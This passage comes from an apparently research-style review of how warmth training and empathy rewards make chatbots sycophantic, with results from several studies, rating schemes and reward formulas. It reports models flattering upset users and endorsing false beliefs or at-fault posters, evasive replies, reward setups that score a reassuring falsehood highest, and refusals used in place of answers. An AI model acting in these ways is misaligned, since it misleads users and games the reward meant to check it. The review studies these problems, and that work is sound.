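| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
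| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A false belief widened the gap by about 3.6 points and an emotion by about 1.4. Adding both to the original gap gives 12.4, close to the 12.1 observed when both were present. This is only a rough check because the estimates come from different regressions, but it gives no sign that emotion makes warm models especially likely to accept false beliefs. Sadness widened the gap even when the user stated no belief. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly, and expressions of admiration for the chatbot narrowed it to 5.24 points.

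The abstract reports a much larger effect, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The main text does not explain how Ibrahim and colleagues calculated this range. It cannot describe the averages, which exceed 10 points only when the user expresses sadness or states a false belief, and never come near 30. The range may describe individual models on individual tasks, where results varied much more. The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) instead reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different measure. A rise in the error rate from 20% to 30% is 10 percentage points, but 50% more mistakes. By that relative measure, the average increase across tasks was 60.3%.

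The warm models are unlikely to have lost ability in general. They did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

In the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a direct, unemotional style and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. Error rates in these cold models rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. Instructing the original models to be warm had effects similar to those of warm fine-tuning, but smaller and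 less consistent.

Some of the warm models' errors resemble the evasive reply about the flat Earth. In an example published by the Oxford Internet Institute, a user asks whether the Moon landings were authentic. The original model's reply confirms that they were. The warm model's reply mentions "lots of differing opinions" and adds that some people believe in the landings while others have doubts. Each statement in the warm reply is true, so a fact-checker assessing them individually would find no errors.

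The results also help quantify the earlier trade-off between ranking answers and ranking chatbots. With weights of 1 for truth and 0.4 for acceptability, an accuracy loss of 0.0743 cancels out an acceptability gain of 0.19, and the loss of 0.119 with sad users cancels out a gain of 0.30. If warmth training raised average acceptability by more than the corresponding amount, the reward would favour the warm model overall.

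### Warmth or the training data?

Neither the warm nor the cold models were trained on the original replies, so the cold control leaves open how training on warm replies compares with training on the originals. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three models of about 8 billion parameters. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source, then trained one copy of each model on the original replies and another on warm versions. Averaged over the models, the losses on the three tests below were almost the same for both kinds of training.

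| Test | Change after original replies (points) | Change after warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift. The models are trained on long, varied conversations but tested on short factual questions, and adapting to the conversations makes them worse at answering the questions.

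This explanation doesn't easily fit the cold models in the other study, which learned from the same kind of conversation and mostly kept their accuracy. But those models were much larger and learned from about a tenth as many conversations. Shi's group also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim's group had the models write free-text answers, which leave more room for evasion.

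The reply also omits the condition in which warmth did the most damage, when an upset user states a false belief. Its emotional benchmark, EmoFact, adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after a question, but not a wrong answer that the user believes. Its separate sycophancy test covers philosophy, politics and language research, where agreeing with the user is often not a factual error. The evidence that warmth does not cause a general loss of knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that warm models correct upset users who are wrong.

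EmoFact showed that emotion alone can change a model's answers. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 1 to 5 points in all six model versions tested. On a medical reasoning test, the untuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred emotional users to crisis services instead of answering. Such a referral may sound caring and contain no false claim, but it doesn't answer a question about a drug dose.

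Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions without training the model. Their results for GPT-4o-mini include its accuracy on TriviaQA and an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of the empathy in its replies to counselling questions.

| Instruction | TriviaQA accuracy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: be accurate and concise | 0.732 | 3.67 |
| Moderate empathy: be warm in every reply | 0.740 | 4.18 |
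| Extreme empathy: put emotional connection first | 0.720 | 4.73 |
| Global warmth: speak as a close friend would | 0.620 | 4.34 |
| Selective empathy: be warm only about emotional matters | 0.746 | 3.35 |

Because selective empathy avoided the fall from 0.732 to 0.620, the paper concludes that applying warmth everywhere caused it. But the selective empathy instruction was to be direct and concise about facts, so its score mainly shows that the model does well on trivia when it isn't trying to be warm. On counselling questions, replies under this instruction were rated less empathetic than those under the minimal instruction. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can correct and comfort someone in the same reply.

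The extreme-empathy result is better evidence that warmth need not reduce accuracy. The extreme-empathy instruction produced higher empathy scores than the global-warmth instruction, but accuracy was almost as high as with the minimal instruction. Something other than warmth in the global-warmth instruction, such as its request for a casual style, may have lowered accuracy. The TriviaQA test may also have marked some correct but chatty answers wrong, because it accepts only answers that match a listed wording.

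An experiment like this can show that an instruction changes a particular model's behavior and that the model can be both warm and accurate. It doesn't test the effect of changing the model's weights through training, and other models may react differently. Given the same global-warmth instruction, Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly on TriviaQA, from 0.664 to 0.692, but fell from 0.743 to 0.579 on TruthfulQA.

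Another result in the reply partly supports the concern about warmth. Shi's group trained two versions of each of the three models on 4,803 new examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version was trained on warm replies throughout, and the other on replies whose tone suited the subject, including firm replies to users who were wrong. Always-warm training barely changed TruthfulQA scores, but it lowered honesty scores on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. The adaptive versions all scored higher than the always-warm ones, at 42%, 51% and 62%. Warmth training may therefore leave a model's knowledge intact while making the model more likely to contradict it under pressure. The comparison doesn't isolate warmth, though, because the adaptive versions also learned from examples of firm correction.

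### When the user's mood is the reward

In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model for empathy. An AI judge scored replies to emotional messages on three aspects of empathy, and the scalar reward combined these scores with a smaller term for general quality. That term included the judge's impression of accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against.

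After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK honesty score from 26% to 20%. These losses are weak evidence, because the experiment was run only once and the MASK drop is only seven or eight of 125 items. They do show that including accuracy in a reward offers little assurance if the judge can't check it.

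In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a chatbot learns from an empathy reward. They used RLVER, a training environment in which a language model plays the user and reports how the user feels at the end of the conversation. The reward is that feeling converted to a number between 0 and 1. In the standard version, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the chatbot isn't told which ones. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different shares of these users, from none to 50%.

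They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as endorsing the poster only if it said the poster wasn't in the wrong and named no fault, so sympathetic replies that also pointed out a mistake did not count.

The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers, users whose mood improved when the chatbot took their side, left this at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3.1 points according to one AI judge and 4.4 according to another. The reward was the user's mood in every case, so the validation-seekers produced most of the effect in this model, rather than empathy training itself. But a second model, based on Llama, became somewhat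 more likely to endorse posters at fault in one run without any validation-seekers.

A chatbot might endorse more people at fault because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it needs less reason to take anyone's side. Signal detection theory separates the two. If $H$ is the share of blameless posters the chatbot endorses and $F$ the share of posters at fault it endorses, then

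$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage to the corresponding point on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the chatbot distinguishes the groups better, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses people more readily. The original model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a $d'$ of 0.69 and a $c$ of 0.07. According to one judge, going from no validation-seekers to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by 0.12. Starting from the original model, these changes would raise endorsement to about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of those at fault.

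The chatbot distinguished the two groups as well as before, but took almost everyone's side more often. A warmer chatbot that contradicts fewer upset users may still be able to recognize their mistakes. As in the hypothetical pool of raters, a learner that couldn't tell people apart settled on a compromise for all of them.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. Endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points when they asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they made no request. Zhang and colleagues also tried using an AI judge's rating of the conversation as the reward, instead of the user's mood. Although the judge's instructions did not mention agreement, training with 50% validation-seekers still raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13 points more than training with none. With the mood reward, the difference was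 17 points. The judge could read the simulated users' reactions, so it probably rewarded agreement indirectly.

When users stated their goal during training, the chatbot learned to respond differently depending on that goal. It endorsed at least 96% of users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the rest. This is better for people who want an honest answer, but probably worse for a distressed person who asks only for reassurance.

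Standard tests did not detect the change. The models trained with validation-seekers endorsed posters at fault 6 to 25 points more often than the original model did, but the Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on a common sycophancy test. Their scores on an emotional intelligence test showed no pattern. The validation score from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, didn't rise either. It counted most warm replies as validating even when they pointed out the poster's fault, so it could not show whether a model had gone from correcting posters sympathetically to endorsing them.

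Before testing, Zhang and colleagues predicted that two published empathy-trained models would endorse posters at fault who asked for honesty more often than their base models did. One model did so by 3 to 6 points, depending on the judge. The prediction failed for the other, MINT-4B, which showed no increase according to one judge and a barely significant 2.6 points according to the other. Five of the six usable published models showed the effect under both judges, but these models differ from their base models in ways besides empathy training. The controlled experiments are better evidence, although they relied on simulated users and on readers' moral verdicts. A chatbot that endorses people at fault may not be equally willing to endorse a false medical claim.

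### Scoring firmness and sympathy separately

Pulipaka and colleagues designed FIGS to avoid a problem with ELEPHANT's validation score. They object that ELEPHANT treats acknowledging a person's feelings as sycophancy, so warranted sympathy can count as a failure. Research on preference data has the same problem. If a measure of validation gives a sympathetic correction and a sympathetic endorsement the same score, a finding that raters prefer validating answers doesn't show which of the two they prefer.

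FIGS has 500 scenarios in which a language model plays a user and pressures a chatbot over five exchanges. An AI judge gives each conversation one score for sycophancy and another for "calibrated validation". Seven rules cover sycophancy, including that the chatbot should hold its position when the user insists without new evidence and change it when the evidence changes. Three rules cover validation and require the chatbot to acknowledge what the user shared, represent it accurately and leave personal decisions to the user.

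In one example, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects the delay was deliberate. A chatbot fails on validation if it points out the lack of evidence but ignores the frustration, and fails on sycophancy if it acknowledges the frustration but agrees that the delay was deliberate.

Both scores run from 1, a pass, to 4. For sycophancy, the judge identifies the sentence that most favours the user's unsupported view and checks how the reply would change without it. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same and serious if the takeaway would change. For validation, the judge checks whether the reply would still address the user without its sympathetic words. Otherwise, a stock phrase such as "that sounds hard" could earn credit for sympathy by itself. On held-out conversations, the judge agreed with human ratings about as closely as people had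 agreed with one another on an earlier set.

Pulipaka's group tested eight recent models with an ordinary instruction and with a "factual" one that put accuracy first. With the ordinary instruction, between 26.2% and 64.4% of conversations failed on sycophancy, while seven of the eight models failed on validation at most 5.5% of the time. The factual instruction sharply reduced sycophancy in every model but raised validation failures in all eight. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and its validation failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third instruction asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash were typical in direction but unusually large:

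| Instruction | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Factual | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Firm and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |

If a developer looked only at sycophancy, the factual instruction would seem best. Separate scores let the developer see that, compared with the combined instruction, it prevents 17.5 points of sycophancy failures but adds 40.9 points of validation failures. If the two scores are merged into a single number, the factual instruction scores higher only when a sycophancy failure counts more than about 2.3 times as much as a validation failure.

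The combined instruction reduced sycophancy in all four models tested with it, and none had more than two validation failures in 110 scenarios. This suggests much of the coldness is avoidable. But the researchers wrote the instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so the results may not carry over to other tests. They also warn against using the judge as a reward model, because a chatbot could learn to meet the ten rules as the judge applies them without becoming more honest or considerate. These results don't show whether separate rewards could preserve both qualities during training.

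### What would test the reward models themselves?

Delusions are the most serious version of the problem, and several studies have tested how chatbots respond to them. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found that chatbots in simulated conversations reinforced users' delusions and failed to offer adequate help. The researchers believe the main cause is training for agreeableness, but they don't report this as a finding.

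*Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates distress from delusion more carefully. It used 40 real cases to create 30 simulated users, whose distress developed in three ways. Each user appeared in matched conversations with and without delusions. The study included 4,200 conversations with six models and scored replies separately for safety and empathy. In one example, a model recognized the risk to a distressed user without delusions and intervened. When the user described the same kind of distress in delusional terms, the model treated self-harm as meaningful and did not intervene.

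Both studies tested chatbots, so they can't show whether a reward model would have given the harmful replies a high score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested reward models on one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores varied with how positive the word was, how common it was and how the question was framed. A positive tone can therefore influence the score, but these answers contained no factual claims and the questions didn't come from distressed users. A brief literature search found no study comparing reward model scores for replies to emotional and neutral versions of the same false claim, though one may exist.

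Testing whether a reward model scores accuracy separately from warmth when the user is upset would require a crossed design, in which every version of the user's message appears with every kind of reply. For each false claim, researchers would write a neutral message and a distressed one. They would then write replies that correct, endorse or evade the claim, each with and without the same sympathetic opening. Each message would get all six replies, which keeps warmth from varying with accuracy. The correcting, endorsing and evasive parts should also be about equally long, since length alone can affect the score.

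Researchers could not simply compare scores between the two messages, because a reward model may add a different constant to each. They could compare how much the reward favours endorsement over correction for each message:

$$D = \big[r(x_d, y_e) - r(x_d, y_c)\big] - \big[r(x_n, y_e) - r(x_n, y_c)\big].$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_n$ are the distressed and neutral messages, and $y_e$ and $y_c$ are equally warm replies, with $y_e$ endorsing the false claim and $y_c$ correcting it. Each constant cancels within its own brackets. Suppose the correction scores 2.0 and the endorsement 0.8 after the neutral message, while the correction scores 3.1 and the endorsement 3.4 after the distressed one. The advantage of endorsement rises from −1.2 to 0.3, so $D$ is 1.5. A chatbot that initially gave both replies equally often and was then trained at $\beta = 5$ would endorse the false claim 0.2% of the time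 for neutral users and 82% of the time for distressed ones.

A value of $D$ near zero would not rule out a problem. Suppose a correction always scores 1.2 more than an equally warm endorsement, but a sympathetic opening adds 0.5 for neutral users and 1.5 for distressed ones. Sympathy should count for more when someone is upset, but a cold correction would then score 0.3 less than a warm endorsement for distressed users, compared with 0.7 more for neutral ones. Limiting the credit for sympathy or raising the penalty for endorsing a falsehood would fix this. If $D$ is large, limiting the credit for sympathy would not fix the problem, because the reward model is scoring the correction itself lower because the user is upset.

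The design would also need distressed users who are right, so that agreeing with them is accurate. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general penalty on agreement, like the one Fein and colleagues' correction produced, for an ability to recognize false claims. Ibrahim and colleagues' questions could be a starting point because they already have versions with and without emotions and false beliefs. The paired conversations in *Lost in Delusion* could extend the test to delusions, but researchers would still need to write the matched replies.

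## What happens when accuracy conflicts with safety or social norms?

A chatbot can give the flat-earther a reply that is both true and kind, because a gentle correction does him very little harm. Some true answers do harm however gently the chatbot phrases them. Working instructions for an explosive may help someone kill people, an accurate answer about climate change may offend the person who asked, and an honest opinion of a friend's cake may hurt the friend's feelings.

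Declining the request about explosives may be the right response, and it doesn't require the chatbot to say anything false. Declining is harder to justify in the other two cases, where the user usually wants to know the answer. If raters mark down an accurate but unwelcome answer, the reward favours replies that are vague or wrong.

### Refusing, hedging and lying

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal keyless cars without the key. One true answer lists the equipment and the steps. Another gives only an outline: "They relay the key's signal from inside your house to the car. I won't describe the equipment, but a signal-blocking pouch stops it." The chatbot could also refuse ("I can't help with that"), hedge ("It isn't clear that they can") or say something false ("They can't. The doors only open if the key is beside the car").

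The refusal, the hedge and the falsehood are equally useless to a thief, but they affect a car owner differently. After the refusal, the owner knows he has to look elsewhere for an answer. The hedge makes a real risk seem doubtful, and the falsehood may persuade him to leave his key by the front door.

If raters only record which reply is more harmless, and judge this by whether it would help a thief, they will prefer all three replies to the step-by-step instructions and rate the three as equal. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives the three the same score, and the data no longer distinguish withholding the truth from denying it. If a helpfulness score breaks the tie, the false reply may well rank first, because it looks like a complete answer and is reassuring.

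Rating guidelines define harmlessness differently. In *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual chatbot, harmfulness raters counted a refusal as harmless and did not have to judge whether harmful instructions were technically correct. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a bare refusal gets 0 for harmlessness, and only a well-reasoned reply can get 2 or 3. The AI judge in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) gives a single harmlessness score for toxic, biased, misleading and disrespectful language. The false reply about cars should lower that score, but so should an insult, and the score doesn't show which occurred. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) had raters make a single choice covering physical, emotional, psychological and social harm, with credit for emotional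 support, so they could prefer a comforting false reply to an accurate but painful one.

OpenAI's guide for InstructGPT raters, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), comes closest to separating these cases, although raters still gave one overall verdict. Under the guide, hedging about a false premise counts as a failure of truthfulness. For example, "It's not totally clear" is a bad reply to the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail, since she never did.

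### Giving safety its own score

Developers have long recognized that helpfulness and safety can conflict, and several have scored them separately. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta described two reward models, one fitted to comparisons of helpfulness and the other to comparisons of safety. Training used one score or the other for each answer:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

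Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 flagged 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

If Meta had tagged the question about cars as risky, helpfulness would not have counted, and the refusal, the hedge and the falsehood might all have scored close to the maximum. The two models were also less specialized than their names suggest, since the safety model agreed with raters in 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons and the helpfulness model in 62.8%.

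Meta did not score accuracy separately. It defined helpfulness as fulfilling requests and providing the requested information, so a rater who noticed an error could mark the response down for helpfulness. Meta also built both reward models from versions of the chatbot so that all of them would contain the same information, warning that a reward model might otherwise favour hallucinations. But as the tests of reward models showed, a score can fail to reflect information that the network contains.

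Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated safety as a limit. They fitted a reward model $R$ to rankings of helpfulness and a cost model $C$ to rankings of harm, then trained the chatbot to

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm enforces the limit with a penalty weight $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is too high and falls once it is low enough. At any moment the chatbot is still training on a single number, proportional to $R - \lambda C$, but the developer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

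Raters labelled every answer as safe or harmful as well as ranking it, and training pushed the cost model's score, $C$, below zero for safe answers and above zero for harmful ones. Zero therefore means the same thing for every prompt, which a Bradley-Terry fit to comparisons alone cannot guarantee. A developer with answers labelled true or false could fit a cost for falsehood in the same way.

However, the limit applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a condition on every answer, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8 and the chatbot passes at $d = 0$, although one answer in ten is clearly harmful. In later rounds they required an average of −3 or lower, which leaves less room for such cases.

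Dai and colleagues had raters assess helpfulness by clarity, relevance and quality. Their 14 categories of harm included misinformation, but only about ethics, laws and safety. A false date in Roman history would therefore fall outside every category, while a true statement about abortion could count as harmful under "Controversial Topics, Politics". *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a related dataset, made accuracy "the highest priority", but as part of the helpfulness ranking. A reward model trained on that ranking gets a stronger training signal to favour true answers, but its score still combines accuracy with richness of information.

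### Safe completions

OpenAI's method for GPT-5 multiplies the scores. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace training that taught models either to comply or to refuse. Their example is a question about the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge. An earlier model, o3, answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound malicious.

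Safe-completion training first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. A serious violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. This avoids the worst form of the masking that Bao and colleagues criticized in weighted sums, though mild violations can still pay off. An answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ beats one with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$.

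The table applies this formula to the replies about keyless cars, using hypothetical scores from two judges. One judge has information about how thieves relay the signal. The other lacks it, so it scores the false reply as a complete answer.

| Reply | $s$ | $h$, informed judge | Reward | $h$, uninformed judge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outline and advice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
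| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hedge | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Falsehood | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both judges give the instructions no reward, as the policy requires. But accuracy affects the reward only through $h$, so the uninformed judge gives the falsehood the highest reward. A third factor, equal to 0 for any answer that asserts a falsehood and 1 otherwise, would fix this without changing the refusal's reward, if someone could measure that factor.

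The method did improve the qualities it scored. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. External reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. An AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biological risks as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so that gap is weaker evidence for the method.

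None of these evaluations scored accuracy separately. A harmless falsehood counted as safe, and a grader who believed it could also count it as helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that uses this approach, training models to give reasons and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. The reasons and alternatives contain claims that could be wrong, so these responses need more fact-checking than bare refusals.

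### Does rewarding truth create a political lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that rewarding accuracy did not produce political neutrality. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, then compared how reward models scored each side. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary preference data, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

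Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia language model and four datasets, covering common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science and simple facts written by other language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually favoured them more strongly.

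The political lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of an overall difference and an adjustment for that topic, both estimated by a regression. A positive number means the right-leaning statement scored higher. The two kinds of model use different scales, so only the signs are comparable across columns.

| Topic | Ordinary preference data | Truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
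| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

One possible explanation for the left lean is that the truthfulness data contained political claims. Fulay and colleagues found such claims in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, but the lean appeared even after they removed them. Another possible explanation is that false statements and right-leaning ones share a style, such as more frequent negation. To test this, they trained a simple model that only counts short word sequences. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean was not clearly related to that of the larger models.

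Pretraining is another possible cause. A language model may have already learned that certain political positions tend to appear alongside scientific facts, and training it to recognize truth could strengthen this association. Later work offers some indirect support. Murthy and colleagues report that Christian and colleagues traced value biases in reward models back to their pretrained models in 2026. Fulay's group trained truthfulness models only from Pythia, so their experiment can't show how much the starting model matters.

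The result doesn't show that left-leaning positions are more accurate. Many of the statements are about what governments should do, which facts alone can't settle, and there is no correct score for a model trained on science questions to give them. GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for one side than for the other. On average, a classifier gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative.

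But the finding complicates attempts to correct the lean. If a developer adjusted the reward until both sides scored equally on every topic, true claims about the climate could lose points along with opinions about climate policy. To avoid this, the developer would have to separate factual claims from value judgements before scoring either.

### Telling a friend about the cake

Cognitive scientists have studied the third conflict as a trade-off within the speaker. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, applied a 2020 model of polite speech by Yoon and colleagues to chatbots. In its simplest form, a speaker who thinks a cake deserves $s$ stars chooses the words $u$ with the highest value of

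$$U(u) = \phi \log P(s \mid u) + (1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}[V \mid u].$$

$P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally assigns to the true rating. $\mathbb{E}[V \mid u]$ is the rating that listener expects after hearing the words, which represents how good they make the listener feel. The parameter $\phi$ sets the balance between informing and pleasing.

Suppose the cake deserves one star out of five. If the speaker says "terrible," the listener learns the exact rating, so the word is worth $1 - \phi$. If "not amazing" leaves one to four stars equally likely, it is worth $-1.39\phi + 2.5(1-\phi)$. This is higher whenever $\phi$ is below about 0.52, so the speaker chooses the true but vague description. Calling the cake "amazing" would leave no chance of the right rating, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any positive weight on information rules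 it out. This holds only if listeners never take "amazing" to describe a one-star cake. If they allow a 1% chance that it does, the penalty becomes finite, and a speaker with $\phi$ below 0.43 lies.

The full model adds the speaker's wish to appear honest or kind, and gives separate weights to this wish, to informing and to pleasing. Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights, and the $\phi$ a speaker wants to project, from chatbots' choices among eight phrases. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and compared them with people from the 2020 study. When people wanted to be both informative and kind about something bad, they tended to use indirect phrases such as "not amazing".

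By default, reasoning before answering made chatbots project more concern for information, raising $\phi$ by about 0.2. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted the chatbots more than the same goals shifted people. When told to make the listener feel good, all three model families projected kindness but gave little weight to information or the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this pattern as a signature of sycophancy.

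They also followed two smaller open models through preference training. Models trained on data designed to reward truthfulness and instruction-following gave more weight to informing than models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The starting model appeared to matter more than either dataset, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

These weights summarize choices and don't reveal the reward that produced them. The fitted model predicted held-out choices only moderately well, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) also points out that models of this kind mostly explain choices among a few fixed phrases. A chatbot writing freely could say that the cake is too dry and suggest less time in the oven, which is both informative and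 considerate.

### Should approval ever outweigh accuracy?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train AI for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt it to people's preferences only inside those limits. They expect a reward based on approval to reproduce common misconceptions, even though people say they want accurate answers. Because accuracy can be checked against reality without relying on anyone's approval, they propose measuring it with forecasting scores and calibration tests.

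They also reject an exception for good intentions. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits might persuade a patient to keep taking it, and a system rewarded only for health outcomes would learn to exaggerate. They make honesty a limit because a large enough benefit could outweigh it if it were only one term in a sum. Some object that these limits are culturally Western, and they concede that any defence of the limits comes from some tradition. But they argue that the limits differ from contested values because each has a standard independent of popular opinion.

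The opposing view is that accuracy is one requirement of a good answer among several, and that a chatbot that maximized it alone would be tactless and sometimes dangerous. In his 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation", the philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to say what is true, but also to be relevant and to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. A doctor may wait until a patient has absorbed a diagnosis before discussing survival rates. Someone who asks whether a cake is ready to serve is not asking for a critique of it. Details of how to ignite an explosive may be accurate but still not belong in a reply to a stranger.

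The two positions are compatible in most of these cases. Kazeev and Phan limit what a chatbot may assert, but they allow it to refuse, choose its emphasis and reveal information in stages, as an honest clinician would. It can therefore choose which truths to include based on relevance, timing and harm. Under both positions, the outline about keyless cars is acceptable and the false reply is not.

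OpenAI's 2022 guide told raters to usually put truthfulness above helpfulness, but let them prefer a much more helpful output that was only slightly less truthful if the stakes were low. A strict accuracy floor would not allow this, even for small inaccuracies. The guide's rule seems reasonable for a rounded figure in a casual answer, but it depends on raters recognizing how large an error is and how much it matters, which they can't do if they believe the false claim.

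One weakness of a floor on honesty is that a chatbot can always meet it by refusing to answer. Kazeev and Phan intend refusal as a last resort and rely on the reward for competence to prevent overuse. Misleading omissions are harder to deal with. Their definition of honesty excludes answers that are "strategically incomplete" in order to win approval, so the evasive reply to the flat-earther would count as dishonest even though it makes no false claim. To enforce this definition, a judge would have to know what the user needed to hear and why the chatbot left it out.

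## Does training against the reward increase agreement with false beliefs?

A reward model that scores some falsehoods too highly does harm only when someone uses its scores to train a chatbot or to choose between answers. For example, a user might believe that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Before training, a chatbot might confirm this belief 30% of the time and correct it the other 70%. Training on the reward could raise or lower the 30%, and Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions for each.

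### How training changes the rate of agreement

They start from the formula given earlier, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}],$$

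where the covariance and the average $Z$ both run over the original policy's answers. Here $p$ is the rate of agreement before training, $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average weight.

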